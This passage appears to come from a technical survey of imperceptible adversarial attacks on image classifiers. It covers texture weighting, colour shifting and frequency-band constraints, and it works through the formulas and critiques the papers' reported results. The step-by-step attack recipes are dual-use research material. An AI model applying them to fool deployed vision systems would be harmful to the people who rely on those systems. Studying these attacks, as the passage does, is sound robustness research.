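Image engineers have long used masking. *Perception Improvement for Free* (2020) describes just-noticeable-difference models, which were first developed for image compression. Such a model estimates the largest change a viewer will miss at each pixel, based on the pixel's brightness, the contrast around it and the frequencies present. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) uses a map of this kind to hide watermarks, with larger changes allowed where the local gradient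 is stronger.

### Weighting pixels by local variance

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks*, turned masking into a weight for each pixel. They take the standard deviation of the pixel and its eight neighbours, call its reciprocal the pixel's *sensitivity*, and add up the weighted changes:

$$\mathrm{SD}(x_i)=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{9}\sum_{k\in S_i}(x_k-\mu)^2},\qquad \mathrm{Sen}(x_i)=\frac{1}{\mathrm{SD}(x_i)},\qquad D=\sum_i |\delta_i|\,\mathrm{Sen}(x_i).$$

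$S_i$ is the 3-by-3 patch around pixel $i$, and $\mu$ is its mean. Here are two invented patches from one colour channel, in the 256 levels of an image file:

$$\text{sky}=\begin{pmatrix}201&200&201\\202&201&200\\200&202&202\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{grass}=\begin{pmatrix}62&118&85\\131&90&54\\97&73&145\end{pmatrix}.$$

The standard deviation is 0.82 for the sky and 29.3 for the grass, so the sensitivities are 1.22 and 0.034. Changing the centre pixel by 5 levels adds 6.1 to $D$ in the sky but only 0.17 in the grass. In one of their tests, Luo and colleagues capped $D$ at 70, having found by trial that this limit kept the changes from attracting much attention. That cap allows 11 such changes in the sky and about 410 in the grass.

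The attack also needs to know which changes help to fool the classifier. Luo and colleagues define the *gap* as the target class's probability minus the highest probability of any other class, with a smooth approximation of the maximum so that the gap has a gradient. Each pixel then gets a priority:

$$\mathrm{Priority}(x_i)=\frac{\nabla_{x_i}\mathrm{Gap}}{\mathrm{Sen}(x_i)}=\nabla_{x_i}\mathrm{Gap}\cdot \mathrm{SD}(x_i).$$

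The sky pixel would need a gradient 36 times as large as the grass pixel's to have a higher priority. In each iteration, the attack changes the 20 pixels with the highest priority by 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale, about 2.6 levels, and then recalculates the priorities. It stops when $D$ reaches its limit or, in the tests of imperceptibility, when the classifier outputs the target class.

The average $D$ was 45 on MNIST digits and 52 on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour photographs. An older attack that changes a few pixels by the maximum amount scored 80 and 92. The lower scores have the same weakness as a low C2, because Luo and colleagues built their attack to keep $D$ small. Their other evidence is a set of example images.

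The formula has two problems. In a flat patch the standard deviation is zero, so the sensitivity is undefined. This happens across most of the black background of an MNIST digit. The formula also permits changes that are too large in busy areas. Changing the grass pixel by 179 levels would score the same as the 5-level change in the sky. That is more than enough to turn the pixel pure white, which would be visible against the dark grass.

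### Texture is not the same as an edge

A clean edge can also produce a high standard deviation, but a pixel out of place on a straight line is easy to spot. Suppose a dark wall meets the sky along a vertical line, so that every row of the patch has the values 200, 200, 50. The patch's standard deviation is 71, more than twice that of the grass, so Luo and colleagues' formula treats it as a better place to hide a change.

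Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, dealt with this by measuring the variation along the row and along the column separately and using the smaller value. On the vertical edge, the pixels above and below are identical, so the smaller value is zero and the attack cannot touch the pixel. The rule protects only horizontal and vertical edges. They then take the square root of that value to get $\sigma_{ij}$ for pixel $i$ and channel $j$, and allow only changes of the form

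$$y_{ij}=(1+\lambda_i\sigma_{ij})\,x_{ij},\qquad |\lambda_i|\le\kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ here is a limit on the size of the change and not Carlini and Wagner's margin. All three channels share one $\lambda_i$, so the pixel becomes lighter or darker while its colour stays roughly the same. The attack also tries to change as few pixels as possible. These restrictions cost it some success: it fooled standard models on 50 to 70% of images, less than ordinary attacks manage.

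There is some direct evidence that people are less likely to notice changes hidden in busy areas of an image. Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, compared the ordinary iterated gradient-sign attack with a version restricted to regions of high local entropy, where the grey values are varied. They made targeted, high-confidence examples from 80 ImageNet photographs and showed 35 people pairs of images for five seconds each. Participants judged the restricted version identical to the original more than half the time, far more often than the ordinary version.

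In the test by Göpfert and colleagues, participants called the original and its restricted version identical significantly less often than they did pairs that really were identical. This contradicts the researchers' conclusion that people do not perceive the restricted version as different from the original. The researchers also saw some artefacts around pronounced edges, as expected from a measure that does not separate edges from texture.

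Later attacks still use these weights. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) combines Luo and colleagues' distance with Croce and Hein's directional measure to hide adversarial patches, which are small regions where an attacker may change pixels by any amount. It adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. *Uncolorable Examples* (2025) uses another measure of local detail, a Laplacian filter, to mask perturbations that stop a model from colourising black-and-white pictures.

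### Adding texture to PerC-AL

Zhao and colleagues combined masking with colour distance. They compute the standard deviation in each 3-by-3 patch, clip the highest 5% of values, and rescale the result to a texture map $\sigma$ between 0 and 1. In PerC-AL, which alternates between fooling the classifier and reducing the colour difference, the second step then uses

$$C_2^{\text{texture}}=\big\|(1-\sigma)\cdot\Delta E_{00}(x,x')\big\|_2 .$$

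The step that fools the classifier stays the same. If the clipped maximum in a photograph is 40 levels, the grass patch has a $\sigma$ of 0.73 and its colour difference counts for 27% of its full value, while the sky patch has a $\sigma$ of 0.02 and its difference counts for 98%. This favours changes in the grass much less strongly than the 36-to-1 ratio in Luo and colleagues' formula. But at the clipped pixels $\sigma$ is 1 and the weight is zero, so the colour step never reduces a change there, no matter how large it becomes.

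Zhao and colleagues show the perturbation moving out of smooth areas as a result, but on only one photograph, attacked with a confidence margin of 40. They give no scores for the combination and recommend that others investigate it further.

### Color-and-Edge-Aware perturbations

Bassett, Graves and Reilly (2020), in *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations*, wanted the same two ingredients in an attack nearly as cheap as the gradient-sign method. They give each pixel $j$ a colour budget of $\alpha w_j$, measured as plain distance in CIELAB. The weight $w_j$ comes from a Sobel filter, a standard edge detector, and lies between 0 and 1. Each step moves every pixel by its full budget:

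$$\delta_j=-\,\alpha\,w_j\,\frac{g_j}{\|g_j\|_2},$$

where $g_j$ is the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the pixel's three CIELAB coordinates.

The Color-and-Edge-Aware attack uses plain CIELAB distance instead of CIEDE2000 because it gives a simple formula for the best step. In CIELAB, all the colours within a given distance of the original form a ball, and the best step for a linear approximation of the loss goes straight to the ball's surface. CIEDE2000 is not a simple distance in any colour space, and its permitted regions have complicated shapes. An attack that uses it needs either a penalty and a search for the right weight, as in PerC-C&W, or alternating steps. On a graphics processor, ten iterations of the Color-and-Edge-Aware attack took 0.36 seconds, compared with 0.29 seconds for the gradient-sign method.

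However, CIELAB distance estimates what people see in vivid colours less accurately than CIEDE2000 does. On the bright green patch, the shift in blue was more than four times as large in CIELAB distance as in CIEDE2000, so an attack limited by CIELAB distance stops well short of the change that a CIEDE2000 limit would allow.

The attack fooled Inception v3 on 91% of 100 ImageNet photographs, both untargeted and with "coffee mug" as the target. Without the edge weight, it succeeded on all of them. Bassett and colleagues used a neural network that predicts how people would rate a picture's quality, instead of a study with viewers, and the edge-weighted attack changed the predicted ratings least. But the network rates one picture at a time, and a viewer comparing both versions may see a difference that doesn't affect quality.

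The choice of a Sobel filter is questionable. It subtracts one side of a patch from the other, so irregular variation largely cancels out while a clean edge gives the strongest response. For the three patches above, the measures compare as follows:

| Patch | Standard deviation (Luo and colleagues) | Smaller of row and column deviation (Croce and Hein) | Sobel response (Bassett and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
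| Sky | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Grass | 29 | 19 | 83 |
| Clean vertical edge | 71 | 0 | 600 |

The Sobel weight would give the clean edge seven times the budget of the grass. It would leave the sky nearly untouched, but it would allow the largest changes at the pixels that Croce and Hein rule out.

### Moving colour without moving brightness

Croce and Hein change a pixel's brightness and keep its colour. Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*, do the reverse. People see fine detail much better in brightness than in colour. JPEG compression relies on this, often keeping the brightness of every pixel but only one colour value for each block of four. If people don't notice colour that coarse, an attacker should be able to move the colours slightly within the image unseen.

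The method builds on *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018), which fools a classifier by moving pixels instead of adding noise. That attack learns a *displacement field*, a small horizontal and vertical shift for every pixel, with a penalty that makes neighbouring pixels move together. Without the penalty, lines and outlines can become visibly distorted. Chroma-shift avoids this by leaving brightness in place:

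1. Convert the image to a brightness channel Y and two colour channels, U and V.
2. For each pixel, take the U and V values from a slightly shifted position in the original. If the position falls between pixels, average the four nearest, giving more weight to the closer ones.
3. Combine the shifted colours with the original Y, convert back to RGB, and run the classifier.
4. Use the gradient of the loss to update the shifts, and repeat.

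The whole objective is

$$\min_f\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\big(\mathrm{RGB}(Y,\;U_f,\;V_f)\big),$$

where $U_f$ and $V_f$ are the colour channels after displacement by the field $f$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is low when the classifier makes the desired mistake. The objective has no term for visibility. In a stricter "subpixel" version, a $\tanh$ function keeps each horizontal and vertical shift below one pixel, so a pixel can only take on a blend of its own colour and its immediate neighbours' colours. If U reads 20, 20, 80, 80 along a row, shifting the second pixel half a step to the right changes its value to 50.

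Aydin and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50 classifier with CIFAR-10 images, and targeted attacks on Inception v3 with the 1,000 photographs that Zhao and colleagues had used. Besides LPIPS, they report DISTS, a similar network-based measure that also compares texture. Lower scores are better on both.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: success | LPIPS | DISTS | Photographs: success | LPIPS | DISTS |
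|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chroma-shift, subpixel | 88.8% | 0.006 | 0.019 | 86.8% | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Chroma-shift, unrestricted | 98.1% | 0.009 | 0.023 | 96.1% | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| Displacement of all channels | 97.3% | 0.021 | 0.048 | 98.8% | 0.021 | 0.040 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 0.006 | 0.019 | 100% | 0.013 | 0.009 |

Leaving brightness in place more than halved both perceptual scores compared with moving all the channels. The advantage over Carlini-Wagner is much weaker. On CIFAR-10, the subpixel version only matches Carlini-Wagner's scores and fails on 11% of the images. On the photographs, chroma-shift has a lower LPIPS, but the averages cover only successful attacks and so exclude the 13% of images on which it failed. Aydin and colleagues had also removed the least colourful images beforehand, 1,467 of the 10,000 in CIFAR-10 and 97 of the 1,000 photographs.

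### The 2023 follow-up

Aydin and Temizel (2023), in *Adversarial Image Generation by Spatial Transformation in Perceptual Colorspaces*, kept all 1,000 photographs. They moved the colour channels of two other spaces: YCbCr, the digital counterpart of YUV, and CIELAB. The loss was Carlini and Wagner's, with a margin $\kappa$ of 0 or 10. These are the targeted success rates:

| Version | All RGB channels | Colour channels of YCbCr | Colour channels of CIELAB |
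|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted, $\kappa=0$ | 100% | 95.0% | 95.7% |
| Unrestricted, $\kappa=10$ | 100% | 83.8% | 87.3% |
| Subpixel, $\kappa=0$ | 99.8% | 86.1% | 89.2% |
| Subpixel, $\kappa=10$ | 99.7% | 47.0% | 53.2% |

The choice of colour space made little difference. CIELAB gave slightly higher success rates, and YCbCr gave slightly lower LPIPS (0.012 against 0.014 for the subpixel version at $\kappa=10$). Changing all the RGB channels gave an LPIPS of 0.222, but Aydin and Temizel had switched off that attack's smoothness penalty, which is meant to limit visible distortion. The scores for the colour attacks also cover only the photographs on which they succeeded, about half of the total.

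Requiring a confident error worsened the results of the subpixel version far more than those of the unrestricted one. Aydin and Temizel attribute this to JPEG compression, which most of the photographs had already undergone. Neighbouring pixels therefore often had the same colour values, so a shift of less than a pixel changed little. They think CIELAB also had a small lead because JPEG reduces colour detail in YCbCr.

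### Where each method fails

Texture weighting cannot hide a change in a flat area, because there is no texture to mask it. If the attack is not allowed to change flat areas, it fails on some images, as Croce and Hein's success rates show. If the weighting only discourages such changes, the optimiser can still make them when the classifier depends on those pixels, and viewers may see them.

Colour displacement works only where neighbouring pixels differ in colour. In a uniform area, every pixel receives the colour it already had. A greyscale image has no colour to move, and 3.2% of the photographs in the follow-up were greyscale. Most of the other failures were on images with a single hue or very even colour.

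Colour edges can also cause problems, because some combinations of brightness and colour do not exist in RGB. If a light grey pixel, (200, 200, 200), takes its colour from a pure red neighbour, keeping its brightness at 200 would require a red value of 379, but the maximum is 255. Clipping the value to 255 lowers the brightness to 163, so the attack changes the brightness channel, which it was meant to preserve. Aydin and Temizel found visible artefacts at borders between red and grey for this reason.

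The two methods therefore suit different images. Grey gravel has plenty of texture but almost no colour to move. A smooth wall painted in two colours of similar brightness has little texture, but displacement can shift the line between the colours. A clear, pale sky has neither texture nor a line between colours, so it suits neither method.

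## Restricting the perturbation to a frequency band

Texture weights and colour shifts determine where in a photograph the changes go, but an attacker can also choose the pattern they form. A perturbation that alternates between lighter and darker from one pixel to the next has a high *spatial frequency*, while a faint stain spread over fifty pixels has a low one. If people notice stains but overlook fine grain, the attacker should restrict the perturbation to high frequencies.

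In this literature, "low-frequency" describes two opposite techniques. A *low-frequency constraint* penalises changes to an image's coarse content, which pushes the perturbation into fine detail. A *low-frequency attack* adds only smooth patterns, usually to save time or get past a defence, and the result can be easier to see.

### The Haar wavelet transform

A wavelet transform splits an image into one coarse band and three bands of fine detail, and it loses nothing, so the split can be undone exactly. The simplest version, the Haar transform, works on each colour channel separately and cuts it into blocks of 2 by 2 pixels. From a block with $a, b$ in the top row and $c, d$ in the bottom row, it computes

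$$x_{ll}=\tfrac{a+b+c+d}{2},\quad x_{lh}=\tfrac{a+b-c-d}{2},\quad x_{hl}=\tfrac{a-b+c-d}{2},\quad x_{hh}=\tfrac{a-b-c+d}{2}.$$

The coarse band, $x_{ll}$, is twice the block's average. The other three numbers measure the differences between the rows, the columns and the diagonals. Adding and subtracting these four numbers, then halving the result, gives back each pixel. For example, $a$ is half the sum of all four. Dividing by 2 in the transform preserves energy, meaning that the squares of the four numbers add up to the same total as the squares of the four pixel values.

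One perturbation of a block adds 4 levels to every pixel. Another perturbation of the same block is a checkerboard that adds 4 levels to $a$ and $d$ and subtracts 4 from $b$ and $c$.

| Perturbation | L2 | L-infinity | Change in $x_{ll}$ | $x_{lh}$ | $x_{hl}$ | $x_{hh}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4 everywhere | 8 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Checkerboard of +4 and −4 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

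These perturbations have the same Lp norm for every p, but the transform puts them in different frequency bands. An attack can therefore penalise the first without penalising the second.

### SSAH

*Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2022) bases an attack on this idea. This is a different team from the Luo and colleagues who weighted pixels by local variance. One part of the attack, SSAH ("semantic similarity attack on high-frequency components"), fools the network, and the other keeps the coarse band unchanged.

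**The attack on features.** Most attacks push on the class scores. SSAH pushes on the network's *features*, the list of numbers $f(x)$ that the network computes just before its last layer converts them into scores. The attack processes a batch of photographs together and compares features by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. For each altered image $x'$, let $s_o$ be its similarity to its own original and $s_u$ its similarity to whichever other photograph in the batch it resembles least. The attack lowers $s_o$ and raises $s_u$ by minimising

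$$\mathcal{L}_{SSA}=\big[\alpha s_o-\beta s_u\big]_+,\qquad \alpha=[s_o-m]_+,\qquad \beta=[1+m-s_u]_+,$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero and the margin $m$ is 0.2. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are large while a similarity is far from its goal and shrink as it gets closer, so the optimiser works hardest on whichever goal is lagging.

At the start, the altered image is identical to its original, so $s_o=1$ and $\alpha=0.8$. If $s_u$ is 0.1, then $\beta=1.1$ and the loss is $0.8-0.11=0.69$. If $s_o$ later falls to 0.5 and $s_u$ rises to 0.15, then $\alpha=0.3$ and $\beta=1.05$, the difference is slightly negative, and the loss is zero. The altered image's similarity to its original is still more than three times its similarity to the other photograph. Without the weights, the loss would reach zero only when the two similarities were equal, so the weights also make the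 attack stop early, which keeps the perturbation small.

A larger margin stops the attack even earlier, sometimes before the label has changed. With $m=0.4$ on CIFAR-10, the success rate was only 82% without the frequency constraint and 61% with a strong one.

**The low-frequency constraint.** Let $\phi(x)$ be the image rebuilt from the coarse band alone, with the three detail bands set to zero. For the Haar transform, this replaces each pixel with the average of its 2-by-2 block. The constraint is the total absolute change in that coarse reconstruction, and SSAH adds it to the feature loss with a weight $\lambda$ of 0.1:

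$$\min_{x'}\;\lambda\,\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_1+\mathcal{L}_{SSA}(x,x').$$

Adding 4 to a whole block costs 16 before weighting, and the checkerboard costs nothing. The full procedure is:

1. Start from a batch of unaltered photographs.
2. Rewrite each pixel value through a $\tanh$ function, as in the Carlini-Wagner attack.
3. Compute the features of the altered image and its cosine similarity to every original in the batch. Keep $s_o$ and the lowest of the others.
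4. Compute the two weights and the feature loss.
5. Compute the coarse reconstructions of the original and the altered image, and the L1 distance between them.
6. Take one gradient step on the weighted sum, then return to step 3. The ImageNet attack runs for 200 iterations.

The objective does not use class labels. For a targeted attack, Luo, Lin and colleagues replace the least similar photograph with one from the target class.

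Once the feature loss reaches zero, only the constraint still acts on the image, and it shrinks coarse changes but not fine ones. The constraint also depends only on the perturbation, not on the photograph, because $\phi$ is linear and so $\phi(x')-\phi(x)=\phi(\delta)$. It doesn't penalise a checkerboard in either clear sky or grass, although a viewer is more likely to notice the pattern in the sky. Luo, Lin and colleagues show perturbations gathering along edges and in complex textures over the iterations. The constraint can cause this only indirectly, if fine patterns in those places have the most effect on the network's features.

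The boundary between coarse and fine also depends on where the blocks fall. Consider vertical stripes that are two pixels wide, alternately 4 levels lighter and 4 levels darker. If each stripe fills a column of blocks, the stripes count in full toward the constraint. If they move one pixel to the right, a change no viewer would see, every block contains one lighter and one darker column. The block averages then do not change, and the stripes do not count toward the constraint at all.

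### Results on ImageNet

Luo, Lin and colleagues attacked a normally trained ResNet-50. These are the results for untargeted attacks. The last column shows their own measure, the L2 change in the coarse reconstruction.

| Attack | Success | L2 as reported | Largest change (0 to 1) | FID | Coarse-band change as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, bound of 8 levels | 99.98% | 54.97 | 0.03 | 45.51 | 17.41 |
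| Carlini-Wagner | 99.27% | 1.51 | 0.04 | 12.14 | 0.67 |
| PerC-AL | 98.78% | 4.35 | 0.12 | 11.56 | 1.59 |
| SSAH without the constraint | 98.56% | 2.34 | 0.01 | 4.63 | 1.05 |
| SSAH | 98.01% | 1.81 | 0.01 | 3.90 | 0.06 |

The last two rows show the effect of the constraint alone. Adding it cut the coarse-band change from 1.05 to 0.06 and lowered the success rate by about half a percentage point. For targeted attacks, the cut was proportionally smaller, from 1.94 to 0.47.

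The reported distances are probably squared, although the paper defines them as plain norms. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size for ResNet-50, has 150,528 values. Changing every value by 8 levels would give an L2 norm of about 12, so PGD cannot have reached 55, or 17 in the coarse band, with changes limited to 8 levels. If both columns are squared, the constraint reduced the coarse-band change about fourfold rather than seventeenfold.

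Squares also show where the perturbation went, because the energies in the four bands add up to the total. Without the constraint, the coarse band held 1.05 of the total 2.34, and the fine bands held the other 1.29. With the constraint, the total fell by 23%, but the energy in the fine bands rose by about a third, to 1.75. The optimiser therefore removed part of the coarse-band perturbation and moved part of it to the fine bands.

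The comparison with older attacks is less informative. SSAH minimises coarse-band change, so it should do best on that measure, just as PerC-AL does best on colour distance. On C2, Luo, Lin and colleagues report 91 for PerC-AL, 124 for SSAH and 153 for Carlini-Wagner. They also ran Carlini-Wagner with a confidence margin $\kappa$ of 40 and a fixed weight $c$, instead of searching for $c$ as usual. SSAH does not require a comparably confident error. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, raising $\kappa$ from 0 to 40 more than quadrupled Carlini-Wagner's C2, so a run at $\kappa=0$ would probably have come much closer to SSAH or done better on some measures. Even at $\kappa=40$, Carlini-Wagner had a lower L2 than SSAH.

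SSAH does not optimise FID, so its score of 3.90 is a fairer sign of quality, though FID only compares sets of images. But the frequency constraint explains little of the improvement over PerC-AL. The feature attack alone accounts for 6.93 of the 7.66-point gap between the two methods. The self-adjusting weights also lowered FID more (from 5.83 to 4.63) than the constraint did (from 4.63 to 3.90).

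### Attacks that use only smooth patterns

Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, instead restricted the perturbation to low frequencies, to speed up attacks on models whose gradients the attacker cannot see. In such attacks, the attacker submits images and adjusts them based on the model's outputs. One method, the boundary attack, starts from random noise that the model already mislabels and moves towards the chosen photograph in small random steps, keeping only the steps after which the label is still wrong. Most random steps are useless because there are 150,528 values to vary.

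Guo and colleagues draw each random step only from smooth patterns. They use the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of cosine waves, and set the coefficients of all but the lowest-frequency waves to zero. Keeping the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction leaves 2,352 coefficients to choose. On ResNet-50, random noise of a given size changed the label most often at about this setting and least often when it could include all frequencies.

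The restriction excludes some good solutions. When Guo and colleagues ran a white-box Carlini-Wagner attack in the reduced space, it still succeeded on every image, but its mean squared error was 2.5 times as large. Success fell to 95.5% with a sixteenth of the frequencies and to 56% with a thirty-second. The trade is worthwhile for an attacker who pays for each query. The restriction cut the median number of queries from 4,020 to 1,128 for the boundary attack, and from 22,389 to 12,444 for a targeted attack that estimates gradients from the model's scores. *GSBA$^K$* (2025), another black-box attack, still uses the technique, drawing its noise from 9,408 low-frequency coefficients of a 224-by-224 image.

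Guo and colleagues call the changes imperceptible, but they counted a run of the boundary attack as successful once the mean squared error was below 0.001. That threshold corresponds to a typical change of 8 levels in each value and an L2 norm of about 12. DDN, which has access to gradients, needed an average L2 norm of 0.38 on ImageNet.

Smooth patterns could work better because they are smooth or simply because there are fewer of them to search. To separate these explanations, *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) compared four versions of an iterated gradient-sign attack, each with the same number of cosine coefficients. The versions used the lowest frequencies, the middle ones, the highest ones or a random selection. The low-frequency version always did best, so a smaller search space cannot be the whole reason.

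They then tested transfer to the leading defences from a 2017 competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Each defence put a preprocessing step in front of an adversarially trained network. The table shows untargeted success rates for a single gradient step with a bound of 16 levels.

| Made on | Tested on | All frequencies | Smooth patterns only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three ordinary networks | An ordinary network | 33% | 28% |
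| Three ordinary networks | The hardened network | 12% | 21% |
| Three ordinary networks | The winning defence | 6.5% | 22% |
| Three hardened networks | The hardened network | 5.9% | 30% |
| Three hardened networks | The winning defence | 3.9% | 29% |

The restriction slightly weakened attacks transferred between ordinary networks but made attacks on the defences much stronger. Against these restricted attacks, the preprocessing step in the winning defence added almost no protection to that of the hardened network. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker conclude that the defences had worked only because attackers' perturbations contained so much fine detail. On CIFAR-10's small images, restricting the attack to smooth patterns always made it less effective.

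At a bound of 16 levels, the researchers could see the smooth patterns that the restriction produced, although they describe unrestricted perturbations with the same bound as imperceptible. People in the pictures were still recognisable as people, but the images had clearly been altered.

A later method has a misleading name. Wang, Shi and Wang (2023), in *LFAA*, short for "Low-Frequency Adversarial Attack", do not restrict the perturbation to smooth patterns. They blur the photograph with a 17-by-17 filter, add the output of a generator network, and clip the result to within 16 levels of the original:

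$$x'=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(G(x,t)+W*x\big),$$

where $W*x$ is the blurred image and $G$ is the generator, which they train to make a classifier output the target class $t$. The blur removes the photograph's fine detail, and the generator supplies new detail that contains texture typical of the target class. It also disturbs the coarse content, so the attack belongs to neither camp.

The idea came from an experiment without any optimisation, in which Wang and colleagues replaced the fine detail in 1,000 ImageNet photographs with that of a picture of a bull mastiff. Depending on the network, 21% to 42% of the images changed label, but at most 6% were classified as bull mastiffs. The trained generator was far better at reaching a target. Examples made with a ResNet-50 were classified as the target class by a DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, 80% of the time, compared with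 55% for the best earlier generator and 10% for the best method without a generator.

### Whether people miss fine detail

SSAH rests on two assumptions: that people do not see changes in fine detail, and that classifiers are strongly affected by them.

To measure how well people see fine and coarse patterns, vision scientists show them stripes of a given width and lower the contrast until the stripes disappear. The lower the contrast at which a person can still see the stripes, the higher that person's *contrast sensitivity*. Sensitivity peaks at a spatial frequency of a few cycles per degree of visual angle (one cycle is a light stripe and a dark stripe) and falls at lower and higher frequencies. Beyond about 50 or 60 cycles per degree, even black and white stripes blend into grey.

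The unit matters because a degree of visual angle covers more of the screen when the viewer sits further back. An image file has no fixed frequency in this sense. On a desktop monitor with 96 pixels to the inch, the frequencies in cycles per degree are roughly:

| Viewing distance | Stripes repeating every 2 pixels | Stripes repeating every 10 pixels | Every 2 pixels, image enlarged four times |
|---|---|---|---|
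| 30 cm | 10 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 60 cm | 20 | 4 | 5 |
| 120 cm | 40 | 8 | 10 |

At 60 cm and at its original size, an image's finest stripes are well past the peak, while stripes that repeat every 10 pixels are close to it. A constraint that protects 2-by-2 averages therefore pushes the perturbation towards finer detail, which is harder to see. But if the viewer enlarges the image four times, its finest stripes move to the peak. This matters most for CIFAR-10, because its images would be less than a centimetre wide on this monitor at their original size, so anybody inspecting one enlarges it.

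Sensitivity also falls at the lowest frequencies, on the left side of the hump, so a gradual change in brightness across the whole picture is hard to see. SSAH still penalises such a change in full because it lies entirely in Haar's coarse band, which combines the frequencies that people see best with some that they see poorly.

The general tendency still favours SSAH. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how training data affects robustness, describes experiments in which people were generally more sensitive to low-frequency changes than to high-frequency ones. The size of the change also matters, which probably explains a disagreement over whether smooth patterns are visible. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker saw them at 16 levels. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) calls them imperceptible on larger images, but its ImageNet attacks used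 a bound of 4 levels. Both teams judged visibility from example images.

### Whether classifiers depend on fine detail

The best-known evidence comes from Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. They removed so much of the low-frequency content from ImageNet photographs that people could barely see what was left, and they had to amplify the images to print them. A network trained and tested on the filtered images was still right more than 50% of the time. Another network, trained and tested on images so blurred that they looked like globs of colour, was right more than 30% of the time.

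This work shows that fine detail carries enough information to classify photographs. It doesn't show how much an ordinary network uses fine detail when given unfiltered images, because the networks tested were trained only on filtered images and had to use what remained. Luo, Lin and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they cite it as proof that fine detail can largely determine a network's predictions.

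In a second experiment, which bears more directly on attacks, Yin and colleagues added a single wave pattern to each image, always with the same L2 norm, and recorded the error rate for each frequency. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, networks with ordinary training were highly sensitive at all but the lowest frequencies, so moderately coarse patterns could fool them as well as fine ones. Yin and colleagues also ran PGD on a CIFAR-10 network and found that its perturbations were spread evenly over the frequencies. Natural images contain mostly low frequencies, so an even spread looks like fine grain by comparison. In the heading for this part of the paper, they describe adversarial examples as "not strictly a high frequency phenomenon".

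Maiya and colleagues argue that which frequencies matter most depends on the dataset. They measured how strongly each frequency in the perturbation affected the network's output, then ran attacks restricted to one frequency at a time. High frequencies mattered most for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, while low to middle frequencies mattered most for ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They found the same pattern with a second kind of network. The pattern also held after they shrank the larger images, which suggests that image size alone is not the cause.

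They also trained networks on images from which they had randomly deleted 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies. Accuracy fell by about 2 points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. Many earlier claims that adversarial examples are high-frequency noise came from experiments on CIFAR-10, where the claim is closest to true.

In Maiya and colleagues' method, the L-infinity version of the restricted attack takes the sign of each gradient value after filtering, which leaks some of the perturbation into other frequencies. They acknowledge this weakness. They repeated the gradient measurements with L2 attacks, which don't have this problem, and saw no difference.

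SSAH's results provide an independent check. If the reported distances are squared, dividing the coarse-band change by the L2 column gives the share of each perturbation's energy in the coarse band. A perturbation spread evenly over the four bands would have 25% of its energy there. The table includes CIFAR-100, whose photographs are the same size as CIFAR-10's but are divided into 100 classes.

| Coarse-band share | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
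|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated gradient sign | 27% | 38% | 42% |
| PGD | 27% | 33% | 32% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 28% | 37% | 44% |
| SSAH without the constraint | 24% | 35% | 45% |
| SSAH | 12% | 29% | 3% |

On CIFAR-10, the unconstrained attacks are spread almost evenly across frequencies, as Yin and colleagues found. On ImageNet they lean towards the coarse band, as Maiya and colleagues would predict. The attacks on CIFAR-100 also lean that way, although its images are no larger than CIFAR-10's and the attacked network had the same design. This again suggests that the data, not the image size, explains the difference. The constraint nearly emptied the coarse band on ImageNet but made little difference on CIFAR-100.

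Together, these experiments undermine the idea that classifiers are fooled mainly through fine detail. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) describes the field's findings as contradictory and notes that attacks on both bands at once can outperform attacks on one. The networks used by Yin, Maiya and Sharma's teams were all convolutional networks, which build features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Newer image models often use transformers, which compare distant parts of an image directly and may respond to frequencies differently.

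SSAH can work without the stronger claim that ordinary networks are most sensitive to fine detail. It only needs them to be sensitive enough for the attack to succeed, and a success rate of 98% with 3% of the energy in the coarse band shows that ResNet-50 meets this condition. The attack is less efficient, though, because the fine bands have to carry about a third more energy than they otherwise would.

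Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training made CIFAR-10 networks much less sensitive to high frequencies and slightly more sensitive to the very lowest, so PGD's perturbations shifted towards low frequencies. *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) reports the same difference between an ordinary and a hardened ImageNet network. Maiya and colleagues tried adversarial training with perturbations from one frequency band at a time. Training against middle or high frequencies protected networks over a fairly broad range of frequencies, while training against low frequencies protected them over a narrower one. A defender can therefore remove much of a network's weakness to fine detail, and the remaining weakness is to the smooth patterns that Sharma, Ding and Brubaker could see.

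## Attacks that work on pixels and frequency coefficients together

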